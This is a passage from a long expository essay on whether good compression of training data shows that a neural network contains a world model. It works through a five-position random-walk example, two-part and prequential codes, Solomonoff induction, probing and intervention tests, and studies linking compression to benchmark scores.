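# Does compressing its training data well show that a neural network contains a world model?

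## Description length, and three things "contains a model" can mean

At each step, a neural network that predicts a sequence assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until the items that do come next tend to have high probability. A lossless compressor, a program that rewrites data in fewer bits and later restores it exactly, can use these probabilities. So a network that predicts its training data well also provides a short code for that data. Many people also conclude that the network must contain a *world model*, an internal counterpart of the *generator*, the process that produced the data. For the records of a board game, the generator is the rules and the players' choices. For a table of planetary positions, it is the planets moving under gravity.

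The idea is older than deep learning. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) connects it with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's hypothesis that "comprehension is compression", and with Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of inference, from the 1960s, which favours the shortest program that produces the data. Large language models have made it more compelling. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mostly on text, to compress small patches of photographs and snippets of recorded speech. Chinchilla shrank the images to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced them to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, and how much they show depends heavily on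 whether that omission is fair.

### Prediction as compression

The *description length*, or *codelength*, of some data is the number of bits it takes to transmit the data without loss under a stated coding scheme. A symbol to which the scheme gives probability p costs about log₂(1/p) bits. An event with probability 1/2 costs one bit, an event with probability 1/8 costs three, and a certainty costs nothing. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the items before it, so the costs add up:

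$$L(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

Training minimises this same sum. Practitioners call it the cross-entropy loss, or log loss, and usually report it as an average per token (one item of the sequence). Multiplying the average by the number of tokens, and converting from natural logarithms to base 2 if necessary, gives a codelength in bits.

Conversely, as Delétang and colleagues explain, any compressor implies a predictor. The predictor assigns each sequence a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length, so continuations that compress well are likely.

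A toy world small enough to work out by hand illustrates this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on the movements of a walker along a line, which has five positions in their largest version. At each step the walker emits the token L (one position to the left), R (one to the right) or "stay", chosen uniformly from the moves allowed at its position. The only restriction is that it cannot step off the line, so L is barred at position 1 and R at position 5. Every sequence starts at position 1 and lasts 100 tokens. The network sees only the tokens, but because the start is fixed, the tokens so far always determine the walker's position.

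Suppose the walker emits R, R, stay. A predictor with the right probabilities gives these tokens 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3, a product of 1/18, so the ideal code length is log₂ 18, or about 4.17 bits. The standard way to reach that length in practice is *arithmetic coding*. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, in an agreed order (say L, stay, R). At position 1, "stay" has the lower half and R the upper half. The first token is R, so the sender keeps the upper half and divides it into thirds for the three moves possible at position 2. The second R narrows the interval to the top third, from 5/6 to 1. The final "stay" selects the middle third of that, from 16/18 to 17/18, whose width is the product of the three probabilities. The sender then transmits enough binary digits to identify this interval. Five are enough,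 because every number whose binary expansion begins 0.11101 lies inside it. The receiver makes the same divisions and, at each step, reads off the token whose part contains the number.

The code length is rounded up, here from 4.17 bits to five, only once per message. Blier and Ollivier put the loss at no more than one bit for a whole dataset and ignore it after that.

### What the walker costs

The *entropy rate* is the average code length per token for a predictor that has the true probabilities. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no code for a long walk can average less than this. Computing the entropy rate requires knowing how often the walker visits each position in the long run.

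The walk's long-run (stationary) distribution is (2, 3, 3, 3, 2)/13. Each position's weight is the number of moves allowed there, and the weights sum to 13. Since the walker chooses uniformly, each allowed move carries a weight of one. Position 1 receives one unit from its own "stay" and one from the L at position 2, which restores its weight of 2. Position 3 receives one unit from each side and one from itself, which restores its weight of 3. The same holds at the other positions, so a step leaves the weights unchanged.

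The walker therefore stands at one of the two ends 4/13 of the time, where two equally likely moves cost one bit. It stands in the interior 9/13 of the time, where three equally likely moves cost log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. The entropy rate is

$$\tfrac{4}{13}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{9}{13}\cdot \log_2 3 \approx 1.405 \text{ bits per token.}$$

A predictor could instead ignore all history and use only the overall token frequencies. R is possible at four positions, L at four and "stay" at all five, and these thirteen moves are equally common, so the frequencies are 4/13, 4/13 and 5/13. The entropy of that distribution is about 1.577 bits.

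A predictor that uses the last token does slightly better. After an R, the walker is equally likely to be at 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the next token is L with probability 3/8, "stay" with probability 3/8 and R with probability 1/4, and encoding it takes 1.561 bits on average. After an L, the probabilities of L and R swap and the average is the same. After a "stay", all five positions are equally likely, so the next token is "stay" with probability 2/5 and L or R with probability 3/10 each, which takes 1.571 bits on average. L and R together make up 8/13 of the tokens and "stay" makes up 5/13, so the overall average is about 1.565 bits per token.

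| What the predictor uses | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all three tokens equally likely) | 1.585 |
| Overall token frequencies | 1.577 |
| The last token | 1.565 |
| The position | 1.405 |

These are long-run figures. A walker that starts at position 1 is against a wall slightly more often than usual in its first steps, which lowers the total for a 100-token sequence by about 0.6 bits.

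The only regularity in this world is the pair of walls. At either end, a wall rules out one of the three moves, which saves 0.585 bits. This happens on 4/13 of the steps, so the average saving is 0.18 bits per step, which accounts for the whole drop from 1.585 to 1.405. The rest of the walk is noise that no predictor can remove.

### Two codes that include the model

So far the receiver has had the right probabilities from the start. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that a language model is a compressor provided that the encoder and the decoder both have the model. But a trained network is itself a product of the data. If the claim is that the network makes the data short to describe, it has to account for how the receiver gets the network. There are two standard ways to do this, and both are easiest to picture with Blier and Ollivier's characters Alice, who has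 the data, and Bob, who wants it.

In a *two-part code*, Alice first sends the model and then sends the data encoded with that model. If θ stands for the weights and L(θ) for the number of bits that describe them, the total is

$$L_{\text{two-part}}(x_{1:n}) = L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the architecture (how many layers, how many units, how they connect) and on a code for writing down weights. Bob cannot work out the weights himself because he has no data to train on. The formula penalizes complexity, so an additional pattern belongs in the model only if it shortens the second part by more bits than it adds to the first.

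L(θ) depends heavily on the code for the weights. The obvious choice is 32 bits per weight, the usual computer format. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) instead write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes few bits, while the smaller number 0.02234 takes many because it is 1117/50,000. The same network has different two-part codelengths under different codes, and a large L(θ) under one of them may only mean that nobody has found a better code.

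A *prequential code* never transmits weights at all. Alice encodes the first item with an untrained network. Both of them then train their copies on that item, Alice encodes the second item with the result, both train again, and so on to the end:

$$L_{\text{prequential}}(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_{i-1}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

where θ₀ is the untrained network and θᵢ₋₁ is what the training procedure produces from the first i − 1 items. What Alice and Bob need to share is the recipe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, list the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its settings. Where training involves chance, Blier and Ollivier add an agreed random seed, so that both sides make identical "random" choices. In a classification task, where Alice sends only labels, Bob also has the inputs.

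Alice can also send Bob the walker's R, R, stay when neither knows anything about walls, if both use a very simple learner. It counts how often each token has occurred, starting every count at one, and predicts in proportion to the counts. The first R takes log₂ 3 bits, because all three counts are equal. The second R has probability 2/4. The counts are then three for R and one for each of the others, so "stay" has probability 1/5. The product of the three probabilities is 1/30, so the sequence takes about 4.91 bits, compared with 4.17 for somebody who already had the true probabilities. Alice never has to send the counts, because Bob can keep the same ones himself.

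Early items take many bits to send in this scheme, and later ones take few, provided the learner generalises from what it has already seen. At the end Bob has the data and can also rebuild the trained network, which is why *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the prequential code as a program that encodes both jointly. The *prequential regret* is the total codelength minus the codelength of the same data under the final trained network. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, this regret bounds in expectation the description length of the trained weights. Bob has to repeat the whole training run to decode the data. Retraining after every item would be far too slow, so people who compute prequential codelengths divide the data into blocks and retrain only between them.

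### Predictive match, decodable state, model in use

Suppose a network has reached 1.405 bits per token on the walker. People who say it contains a model of the walker may mean any of three things.

The weakest is *predictive match*, which means that the network assigns the right probabilities. For the walker, these are 1/2 for each legal move at the ends and 1/3 for each move in between, after every history. Abudy and colleagues use this standard for what they call golden networks, whose whole output distribution matches that of the grammar that generated the data. It is stricter than the usual measures of accuracy, which are based only on the network's top choice. Vafa and colleagues report that on the five-position line, every trained network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time. But "stay" is legal everywhere, so a program that always favours "stay" would also score 100%,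 with no information about the position. The average loss is a much better test, because it reaches the entropy rate only if the probabilities are right on the histories that the generator produces. But it doesn't constrain the network on histories that the generator never produces, such as one in which the walker steps through a wall.

Predictive match doesn't show how a system produces its predictions. In principle, a table could list every possible history of up to 99 tokens with the right probabilities for each. It would have more than 10⁴³ entries, too many to build in practice, but it would match the walker perfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* with a lookup table for noughts and crosses. The table predicts each next board without error, yet it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of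 the game.

The network has a model in the sense of *decodable state* if a simple function, typically a linear one, can recover the generator's state from the activations at some layer. Activations are the numbers that the network's units produce for a given input. Researchers call such a function a probe. In the walker example, the probe should return the walker's position, a number from 1 to 5. The probe has to be simple because a sufficiently powerful one could compute the position from the raw tokens on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

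Li and colleagues add that a state counts as *learned* only if it is not available through an equally simple function of the input. The walker fails this test. Because it never attempts a forbidden move, its position is always 1 plus the number of Rs so far minus the number of Ls, which is a linear function of the tokens. A linear probe that finds the position in a network's activations may therefore have found only information that was already linearly available in the input. Li and colleagues also require that the state not be readable from the output. The walker meets this condition, because the correct output is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4. These positions still differ in what can happen later, so they count as separate *predictive states* (classes of pasts that give the same probabilities for the whole future).

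Even if a probe can decode the state, the network may not use it. The position might be encoded in one group of units while the output depends on another. The strongest sense, *model in use*, requires that internal parts correspond to the generator's states and dynamics, and that the network computes its outputs from them. Intervening on the activations can test this. Suppose the walker is at position 3, and we overwrite the activations that encode its position with those for position 5. If the network computes its predictions from that encoding, the probability of R should fall from 1/3 to zero and the other two probabilities should each rise to 1/2. If nothing changes, the network doesn't use the encoding the probe found. Li and colleagues describe a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the writer was pleased. Experimenters could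 make the network write favourable or unfavourable text by fixing that unit at different values.

That experiment concerns a state, and Li and colleagues deliberately leave the dynamics to future work. The walker's dynamics consist of adding one after an R and subtracting one after an L. A network could recount all the Rs and Ls for every prediction and use the result correctly without ever carrying out a step of the walk. This is a *shortcut*, a computation that gives the right outputs without the generator's steps. Such a network uses the walker's state but not its dynamics. Li and colleagues also allow that a network may rely on a model for part of its behaviour and on *heuristics*, local rules that are often but not always right, for the rest.

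### The argument in four premises

With these terms fixed, the inference from compression to a world model looks like this:

1. The network gives a short code for its training data.
2. A short code has to exploit regularities in the data.
3. Those regularities are regularities of the generator.
4. To capture the generator's regularities is to have a model of the generator inside.

Therefore, the network contains a world model.

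If "model" means a predictive match, the fourth premise is true almost by definition, because a network that has captured every regularity in the walker's tokens assigns the right probabilities. If it means a decodable state or a model in use, the premise is a claim about the network's mechanism, which codelength does not directly measure. It is easy to establish the conclusion in the first, weaker sense and then rely on it in a stronger one.

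People who object to Premise 1 ask which codelength is short. Training shortens the code for the data when the receiver already has the weights. If the weights must be sent too, the total can be longer than the code for the data without a model. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, around 200 times the number needed to send the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images, with no model. They defend the premise using the prequential code, under which their networks do compress the data.

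Hardly anybody disputes premise 2. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) treats it as the basic description of how lossless compression works: common patterns get short codes and rare ones get long codes. A counting argument also supports it. There are few short messages, so few datasets can have one. If labels are drawn uniformly at random, a code fixed in advance has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than about 20 bits. But the premise holds only if the code length includes the bits needed to describe the model. Blier and Ollivier note that image classifiers can memorise random labels. A receiver who already had such a classifier could recover the labels from almost no additional bits, even though the labels contain no regularity. So anyone who defends premise 1 by leaving the weights out of the code length can no longer rely on premise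 2.

The strongest supporters of the inference rely most on premise 3. They hold that a sufficiently short code can contain only the generator's own rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, dispute this for any learner with limited computing power. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computation could run the rules, but a limited one does better to learn the kinds of moving object that emerge on the grid and how they behave. None of these objects appears in the rules. The limited learner's description therefore captures real regularities that follow from the generator, but it does not describe the generator itself.

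The remaining disagreement is over premise 4. Those who hold that many local rules can compress as well as a model deny it outright for the stronger senses. They can draw on Vafa and colleagues, whose networks predicted well on the walker and on the board game Othello but, when retrained on small new tasks that depended only on the state, extrapolated in ways that often ignored it. Those who hold that optimal prediction requires tracking the generator's state accept the premise at least for decodable state, but their argument requires the description to be as short as possible, and premise 1 establishes only that it is short. Others think that premise 4 becomes true only under additional conditions, and they look to *selection theorems*, which show that systems selected for some kind of performance must have some internal structure. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best-known ancestor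 of these theorems in 1970 and took it to show that a minimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Li and colleagues doubt that it applies to neural networks, because it depends on premises they consider very unlikely to hold in practice.

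## The view that a short code requires having found the generator

The strongest defence of premise 3 is based on description length. A predictor can exploit regularities by memorising cases or collecting local rules, but each case and rule takes bits to describe. According to this argument, with enough data, the shortest description is the process that produced the data. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Rissanen developed the underlying theory for programs and statistical models, long before large neural networks existed.

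Solomonoff asked how to predict a sequence when nothing is known about its source. He considered every program that could have produced the sequence so far and weighted each one by its length, so that every additional bit halves a program's weight. Andrei Kolmogorov independently developed a closely related idea in 1965. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record of a million coin tosses can output that record. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because an interpreter of fixed length, written in one language, can run programs written in the other. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x.

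Jorma Rissanen made the idea usable in 1978 by replacing programs with statistical models, whose codelengths can be calculated. His *minimum description length* (MDL) principle prefers the model with the shortest two-part code. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes this as treating learning as compression without overfitting (fitting accidents of the sample).

Chaitin, who also discovered Kolmogorov's definition independently, applied it to science. He treated a theory as a program whose output is the observations, and counted it as an explanation only if the program is shorter than the observations. He credited the idea to Leibniz, who noted that some curve passes through any set of ink spots scattered on paper, so the spots follow a law only if a curve through them has a simple formula.

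*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits Marcus Hutter with the belief that learning to compress well leads to intelligence, which he defines as an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has rewarded better lossless compression of a fixed extract from Wikipedia. Its rules count the size of the decompressor toward the total, so a contestant gains nothing by hiding the text inside the program.

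### Sutskever's version for neural networks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known version of the argument as applied to neural networks. In an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in March 2023, he said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He argued that a system has to understand what in the world creates the statistics of text in order to compress them. Text comes from people, and he held that their thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction.

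He gave a more mathematical version later that year in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. According to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he began by asking why learning to predict text or pixels should help a network do something else its makers want, such as classify images. In supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, he said that a model with low training error and fewer degrees of freedom than training examples is guaranteed to have low error on new examples from the same distribution. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee.

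Sutskever's answer was a thought experiment about two files, X and Y. A good enough compressor that receives them joined together will use patterns in X to shorten its code for Y. If C(·) is the compressed length, then

$$C(X) + C(Y) - C(XY)$$

measures the structure that the files share and the compressor has noticed. Let X be the unlabelled data and Y the task that people care about. The better the compressor, the more help it extracts from X. If a simple function turns the contents of X into those of Y, as translation turns English sentences into French ones, he expected a good compressor to make use of it and perhaps to recover the function internally.

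The best possible compressor would find the shortest program for the data. It can match any rival C by including C's own program, so

$$K(x) \le C(x) + |C| + \text{constant},$$

where |C| is the length of that program. Nobody can build this ideal compressor, but Sutskever proposed that deep learning approximates it. A neural network is a small computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and its weights are the program. Training searches over such programs, and larger networks come closer to the ideal. He added that a full account must also charge for compressing the weights.

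Sutskever also looked for evidence outside text, because he thought the behaviour of GPT models had a simpler explanation, which is that a document with a repeating pattern will probably continue it. He cited OpenAI's Image GPT, from 2020, which learned to predict the next pixel of an image. As its predictions improved, a linear probe on one of its layers became more accurate at identifying the category of the pictured object. This is evidence for decodable state, at least if the object's category counts as part of the state of whatever produced the image. Sutskever's theory predicts that a good compressor will extract useful information, but he said that it does not explain why a network's representations should be linearly readable.

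### What memorising the walker would cost

The walker shows why memorising looks like a poor strategy. Suppose Alice sends Bob an unbroken walk of 10 million tokens using a two-part code. A predictor that tracks the position needs 1.405 bits per token, while one that uses only the overall token frequencies needs 1.577. Over the whole walk, tracking the position saves about 1.7 million bits.

The tracker itself takes very few bits to describe. It is an automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. For each combination of five positions and three tokens, Alice has to specify the next position or that the move is forbidden. That makes fifteen entries with six possibilities each, or about 39 bits. If Bob doesn't already know that the allowed moves are equally likely, Alice must also send eight probabilities, which brings the total to roughly 130 bits.

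The alternative is a table indexed by the last k tokens. It has 3^k rows, and each row needs two numbers, because the third probability follows from the other two. An estimate based on n observations is typically off by about 1/√n, so finer digits would only describe noise. By Rissanen's theory, writing a number to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits, which is 11.6 bits for 10 million tokens.

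| Predictor | Bits for the model | Bits for the data |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally likely | 0 | 15.85 million |
| Overall token frequencies | 23 | 15.77 million |
| Table of the last token | 70 | 15.65 million |
| Table of the last two tokens | 209 | 15.57 million |
| Table of the last eleven tokens | 4.1 million | at least 14.05 million |
| Five-state automaton | about 130 | 14.05 million |

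The eleven-token table takes up more than twice as many bits as perfect knowledge of the position could save, so the whole message is longer than if Alice had used no model. No table that looks at a fixed number of tokens reaches 14.05 million bits, because a long enough run of "stays" can fill all of those tokens and leave the walker's position uncertain.

The flat figure of 11.6 bits somewhat overstates how many bits long tables need. Rows that the walker rarely visits need fewer digits, and about a fifth of the eleven-token rows describe walks that cannot happen, such as those with five consecutive Rs. But even with a more careful code, each additional token of memory multiplies the number of possible rows by almost three, while the number of bits left to save keeps shrinking. A prequential code doesn't avoid the problem, because the learner predicts badly until it has seen enough examples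 for each row.

The counting argument therefore rules out long tables but not short ones. The two-token table takes 209 bits to describe and shortens the encoded data by about 200,000 bits compared with using the overall frequencies. A network that had learned only this table would compress the walk but could not track the position. The argument favors the automaton only if the code has to be the shortest possible, which is a much stronger condition than premise 1.

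The argument also compares the automaton only with tables. The recounting shortcut, which counts the Ls and Rs again at every step and subtracts the Ls from the Rs, gives the same predictions as the automaton, and its program is also very short. Alice might prefer one to the other by a few bits, depending on the programming language, and that small difference would determine whether the shortest description carries out the walker's steps.

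### What Solomonoff's theorem proves

Solomonoff's convergence theorem appears to offer something stronger, because it covers every generator whose probabilities a program can compute. His predictor is a weighted sum of all such candidates. If ν is a candidate generator and K(ν) is the length of its shortest program, the predictor assigns a sequence the probability

$$M(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x_{1:n}).$$

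Call the true generator μ. It is one of the candidates, so the sum is at least as large as μ's own term. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{M(x_{1:n})} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x_{1:n})} + K(\mu).$$

The left side is the predictor's codelength, and the first term on the right is the codelength for someone who knew the generator from the start. They differ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. For the walker, in a language suited to automata, that might be about a hundred bits out of 14 million. At each step, the predictor's expected excess is zero if its probabilities match the generator's and positive if they don't. Since the sum of these excesses stays below a fixed total, they shrink towards zero, and the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

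This is a match in predictions, on the histories that the generator actually produces, and it doesn't show that the predictor's parts resemble the generator. Solomonoff's predictor does contain the generator in one sense, since μ is a term in the sum, but so is every other candidate, and they were all there before any data arrived. The data also can't pick out the generator's mechanism. If the sum ran over programs, with separate terms for the automaton and the recounting shortcut, the ratio of their weights would never change, because both assign the same probability to every walk. The ideal predictor is also uncomputable, so a defender of the inference has to show that a similar result holds for networks.

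### Short networks that generalise

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*. They define a simple programming language with variables, loops, conditional statements and basic arithmetic, and consider a set of examples labeled without noise by a short program in this language. They show that the feedforward network with the shortest description, among all those that fit these labels perfectly, will probably label new examples correctly too.

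A network's description length here is the number of symbols needed to write out its weights, using a shorthand for repeated blocks. Chatterjee and Sudijono first show how to translate any program in their language into a network. A loop becomes the same few layers repeated many times, which takes few symbols to write in the shorthand. A short program therefore always translates into a network with a short description, of length s. If the program fits the data, so does its network, so the shortest description of any network that fits the data is at most s symbols long.

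At most e^(cs) networks have descriptions of length s or less, where c is a constant. If two of these networks disagree on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that they agree on all n training examples is at most (1 − ε)^n. Once n is large enough compared with s/ε, probably no two of them agree on the whole training set but disagree on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The translated program and the shortest network both have descriptions of length s or less and agree on the training set, so they probably agree on all but a fraction ε of new inputs.

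Their example is prime numbers. Someone draws n numbers at random between 1 and N and marks each as prime or not. The theorem guarantees that the shortest network that fits these labels has an expected error rate of order (ln N)/n on new numbers, even though nobody designed it to recognise primes. Only about 1 in ln N of the numbers are prime, so always answering "not prime" has an error rate of about 1/ln N. For the network to be guaranteed to do clearly better, n has to be much larger than (ln N)².

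This result is the best support for the view, because it covers networks and finite amounts of data. But it applies only to the shortest network that fits the data, and it doesn't show that ordinary training finds that network. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If a fraction ρ of the labels is corrupted, the guarantee weakens to an error of order ρ plus a term of order 1/n. The proof also covers only the network's outputs, not how it computes them. The program in the paper tests whether a number is prime by multiplying together all pairs of smaller numbers, but the shortest network could use a completely different method.

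### Recovering the hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, do prove a result about internal representations. Their generator draws hidden (latent) variables z, each +1 or −1, and maps them to the observed data x with a reversible function. They count a representation as having learned the world model if it matches z up to a simple change, such as reordering. Because the generator has no dynamics, this corresponds to decodable state in a static world.

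Fitting the data can't by itself guarantee that a network represents the generator's own variables. If the generator has two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 1 or −1, a network could represent them directly, or it could represent z₁ and the product z₁z₂. The second pair contains the same information, because multiplying z₁ by z₁z₂ gives z₂. A network can solve the same tasks from either pair, so its performance doesn't show which one it uses.

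Zhang and colleagues therefore add a preference for simplicity. Any function of ±1 variables can be written as a sum of products of those variables, and its *degree* is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. They assume that the network minimises the total degree of its representation and of the functions it computes from that representation. In the example, the task "report z₂" has degree 1 for the direct pair and degree 2 for the other pair, while the task "report z₁z₂" has degree 2 for the direct pair and degree 1 for the other. The two representations give the same average degree when all possible tasks are weighted equally, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. If simple functions of the true variables are even slightly more common among the tasks, the direct representation gives a lower average. As the number of tasks grows without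 limit, the simplest solution recovers every hidden variable, up to reordering and changes of sign.

The theorem requires many tasks. For a single task, they prove that computing the answer directly from the data is never more complex than going through a shared representation, so simplicity gives no reason to build one. They suggest that next-token prediction amounts to solving many tasks at once, in which case language models would meet this requirement. The theorem also requires some chance of tasks whose answer is simply one of the hidden variables, though they conjecture that this condition is often unnecessary.

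The result depends just as much on the architecture. A network builds functions from its own components, so a function that is simple in the generator's terms may be complicated to build from those components. Zhang and colleagues prove that recovery still holds if the network's components preserve the degree of each basic function. For some components that do not, the simplest solution is a scrambled version of the hidden variables that still solves every task. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead a network away from the generator's variables if simplicity is measured in terms of such components.

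Their experiments illustrate this on a small scale. Standard networks use rectified linear units, which produce functions made of straight pieces. Such a network can fit x² closely within the training range but go badly wrong outside it. Replacing half of these units with ones that either square their input or pass it on unchanged greatly improved the extrapolation. The same replacement helped a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, predict the paths of thrown and colliding objects with speeds and sizes not seen in training. Both versions of the transformer had almost no error on their training data, so their fit to that data could not have shown which had come closer to the physical law.

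### Compression and benchmark scores

Supporters also point to trained language models, where better compressors tend to be more capable. Huang and colleagues tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character on web pages, code and mathematical papers, choosing recent texts to avoid any that the models had seen in training. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, so scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell. The researchers did not count the bits needed to store the weights, arguing that this number becomes negligible if a model compresses enough data. But their texts total about 330 million characters, and a model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up some 400 times as much space.

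In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with several newer models and found no clear correlation. This was partly due to formatting. On one benchmark, a model returned 136 empty answers, but only one after brief additional training on the expected format. After giving every model such training and using a wider set of coding tasks, they found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the *logarithm* of the score. They suggest that the earlier linear relationship was the tail of this logarithmic curve.

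A single compression figure can also hide differences between models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compared 80 models on newly published text of five types. Models that compressed one type well generally compressed the others well too, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. But after the comparison adjusted for each model's overall performance, compression of code correlated strongly with compression of scientific papers (0.84) and hardly at all with compression of news (−0.015). Two models with the same average codelength may therefore have learned different regularities.

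Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, look inside the models, but they mean something else by compression. They ask how much information a model's internal representation keeps about its input and how much it carries about the output. A representation is well compressed if it discards whatever doesn't help with the output. Their measure is the ratio

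$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)},$$

where X is the preceding text, Y the following text, Z the representation and I the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This is *lossy* compression, and a high ratio is not a short code for the training data.

Across 47 models and six benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance, while information about the output alone had a correlation of only 0.08. During the training of OLMo2 7B, a model with published intermediate versions, the representations first gained information about the output and then lost information about the input. In the 1-billion-weight version, this second phase never properly occurred.

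These results don't establish that the models track anything like a generator's state. Most of the information Conklin and colleagues found concerned the last few tokens, and they liken a language model to a very large, smoothed version of a table indexed by recent words. Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible scrambling of the representation, so it can't show whether separate parts correspond to separate features of the world. For the walker, a representation that kept only what matters for the next token would merge positions 2, 3 and 4, because the next move has the same probabilities at all three. That representation would be ideally compressed in this sense, but it would not record which of the three positions the walker was at.

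Another experiment tests Sutskever's idea of shared structure more directly. Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, classified texts by how well they compress together. Of two texts, let x be the one with the shorter compressed length and y the other. Their *normalized compression distance* is

$$\text{NCD} = \frac{C(xy) - C(x)}{C(y)}.$$

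The compression distance between two texts is small when one helps to compress the other. The classifier gives a new text the label of its nearest neighbours among a few labelled examples. With an ideal compressor, this distance would be optimal in a precise sense, so many people expected better compressors to classify better.

They compared the standard compression program gzip with a small language model, RWKV 169M. When the model's size is not counted, RWKV compressed all three datasets far better than gzip, but classified better on only one.

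| Dataset | gzip: compressed size | RWKV: compressed size | RWKV's classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 78.5% | 24.8% | better than gzip |
| 20News | 59.3% | 20.4% | about the same |
| DBpedia | 82.4% | 24.8% | worse than gzip |

Another standard compression program, lzma, made the AGNews and DBpedia texts longer on average because they were so short, yet it classified them about as well as gzip did. Hurwitz and colleagues used only 100 test texts in each of five trials, so small differences are weak evidence. But two other language models, GPT-2 and OPT, also did better than gzip on AGNews and worse on DBpedia. A 2025 sequel by the same researchers, listed in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), is subtitled "Better compression yet worse accuracy".

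This is a problem for the claim that a shorter code always brings more usable knowledge of shared structure, but it isn't evidence that the language models lack a world model. The distance depends on how much one text shortens the code for another, and a model that already predicts both well may gain little from combining them. Methods that turn compressors into predictors are also weak in general. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good next-token predictors are equivalent to good compressors of a certain kind, but notes that predictors built from compressors have so far performed much worse than leading language models.

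A model can get the same benchmark score by using a model of the world, heuristics or memorised answers. Larger models with more training data also tend to be better at both compression and benchmarks, so the two would correlate whatever mechanism the models use. In their one comparison involving internal representations, Hurwitz and colleagues measured the distance between texts by the models' activations instead of by compression. Accuracy fell for GPT-2 and rose sharply for OPT, although both models compressed the texts about equally well, to between 24% and 27% of their original size.

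## The view that optimal prediction requires tracking the generator's state

The argument from short descriptions works only if the code is as short as possible. Another argument depends instead on what a predictor must distinguish about the past to get its probabilities right. It comes from *computational mechanics*, a theory of prediction that the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues have developed since the late 1980s. If the argument succeeds, a network with a predictive match must also distinguish the generator's states internally, and premise 4 would then come close to establishing decodable state.

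### Predictive states

Predictive states are classes of pasts that give the same probabilities for the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) call them causal states in *Computational Mechanics*, but they use "causal" in a very weak sense, to mean that one kind of event regularly follows another.

The walker has five predictive states, one for each position. The tokens R, R, L and the tokens "stay", R, "stay" both leave it at position 2, and the route doesn't affect what comes next. Positions 2, 3 and 4 give the same probabilities for the next token but not for the next two. The walker can't move left twice from position 2, but it does so with probability 1/9 from position 3. Similarly, it can move right twice from position 3 but not from position 4.

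The current predictive state and the next token together determine the next predictive state. If two pasts give the same probability to every future, this includes every future that begins with a token L, so their predictions still match after L occurs. A predictor can therefore update the state one token at a time without storing earlier tokens.

### Why an equally good predictor can't distinguish less

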